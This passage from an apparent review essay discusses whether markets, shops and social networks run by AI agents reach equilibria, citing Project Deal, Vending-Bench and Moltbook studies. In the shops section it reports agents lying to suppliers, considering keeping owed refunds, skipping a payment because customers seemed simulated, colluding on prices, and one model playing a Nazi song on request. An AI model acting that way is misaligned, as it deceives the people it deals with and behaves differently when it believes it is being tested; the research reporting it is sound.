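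These results make prediction look more feasible, because if a model reliably favours certain conventions, repeated simulations with the same model, memory and instructions should show which ones a deployed group is likely to adopt. However, the study included no deployed groups to check this, and deployed groups may mix models that favour different conventions.

### Agents trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In one week, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human involvement until the owners met to exchange the goods. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

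The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a paper on AI-mediated markets, cites an earlier study from 2025 that also found large differences between models in simulated consumer negotiations. The agreement is limited to average results, because neither the market nor the simulation included a test for an equilibrium.

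An equilibrium analysis would have to treat the choice of model as a strategy. People with the weaker model could have gained by switching, at least if both models cost the same, so their regret was above zero. But they seemed not to notice, since 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets preferred their results with the weaker one. People who cannot see their regret may not switch, so the market could stay for a long time at an outcome that is not an equilibrium.

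More recent simulators resemble this market more closely. In *BazaarBench* (2026), each agent both buys and sells. It can buy only through a formal offer command, whereas Anthropic's agents had no fixed negotiating procedure. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market that regularly removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Game theorists use a similar process to find stable outcomes, but *Diagon* reports inequality and trading patterns instead of equilibria.

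### Shops run by agents

Shops allow a more direct comparison, because the company Andon Labs has built both simulated and real ones. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one of the simulations, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with stock, prices and sometimes dishonest suppliers. Many models make a profit in it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, and none made a meaningful profit.

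In the real shops, customers caused a large part of the trouble. One persuaded an agent to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. In the simulations, the agents were more often the ones who behaved badly. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) reports that they lied to suppliers and considered keeping refunds they owed. One agent reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so part of the difference may be due to agents recognising that they are being tested. The models and instructions also differed between the simulated and real shops, so the cause is hard to isolate.

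Some of the real shops had several agents. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second agent acted as chief executive and supervised the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the shop gave money away in other ways, as refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw an operations agent try to overrule or bypass the chief executive. This stability is consistent with an equilibrium, but nobody tested whether an agent could have gained by disobeying.

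The simulations that most resemble a game between rivals have no real-world counterpart. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on three models that ran competing simulated machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices, as the Q-learning sellers did, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. The seven real machines were in the offices of different companies, so their results cannot show whether agents in direct competition would form or break such a cartel.

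Real shops also provide very few observations. A café in Stockholm lost about $6,000 before fixed costs under Gemini 3.1 Pro and did somewhat better under GPT-5.5, but Gemini had run it during the unusual publicity of the café's launch. Petersson is therefore trying to copy real situations into simulations. An agent running a radio station had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request, and the team replayed that request 25 times for each model tested. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. This method makes a single incident repeatable, but it measures one agent's response to a fixed request, not how agents and listeners would adapt to each other.

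### A social network of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 active ones, with 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) reports that groups of agents in earlier experiments developed conventions and lasting patterns of interaction. Agents on Moltbook appear less social. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) finds a sparse network in which a few agents attract most of the attention and seldom return it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be largely a superficial imitation of human discussion, without sustained exchanges. One likely reason for the difference is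 that agents in a naming game earn points for coordinating, while agents on Moltbook have no comparable reward.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the agents responding to one another. *MoltNet* (2026) cites evidence that humans started many of the viral episodes, and *Form Without Function* (2026) links the agents' behaviour to the instruction files the site gives them. These studies measure activity and network structure, not equilibria. To test for an equilibrium, researchers would first have to establish what each agent gains from a post or a reply, because they cannot calculate an agent's regret without those payoffs.
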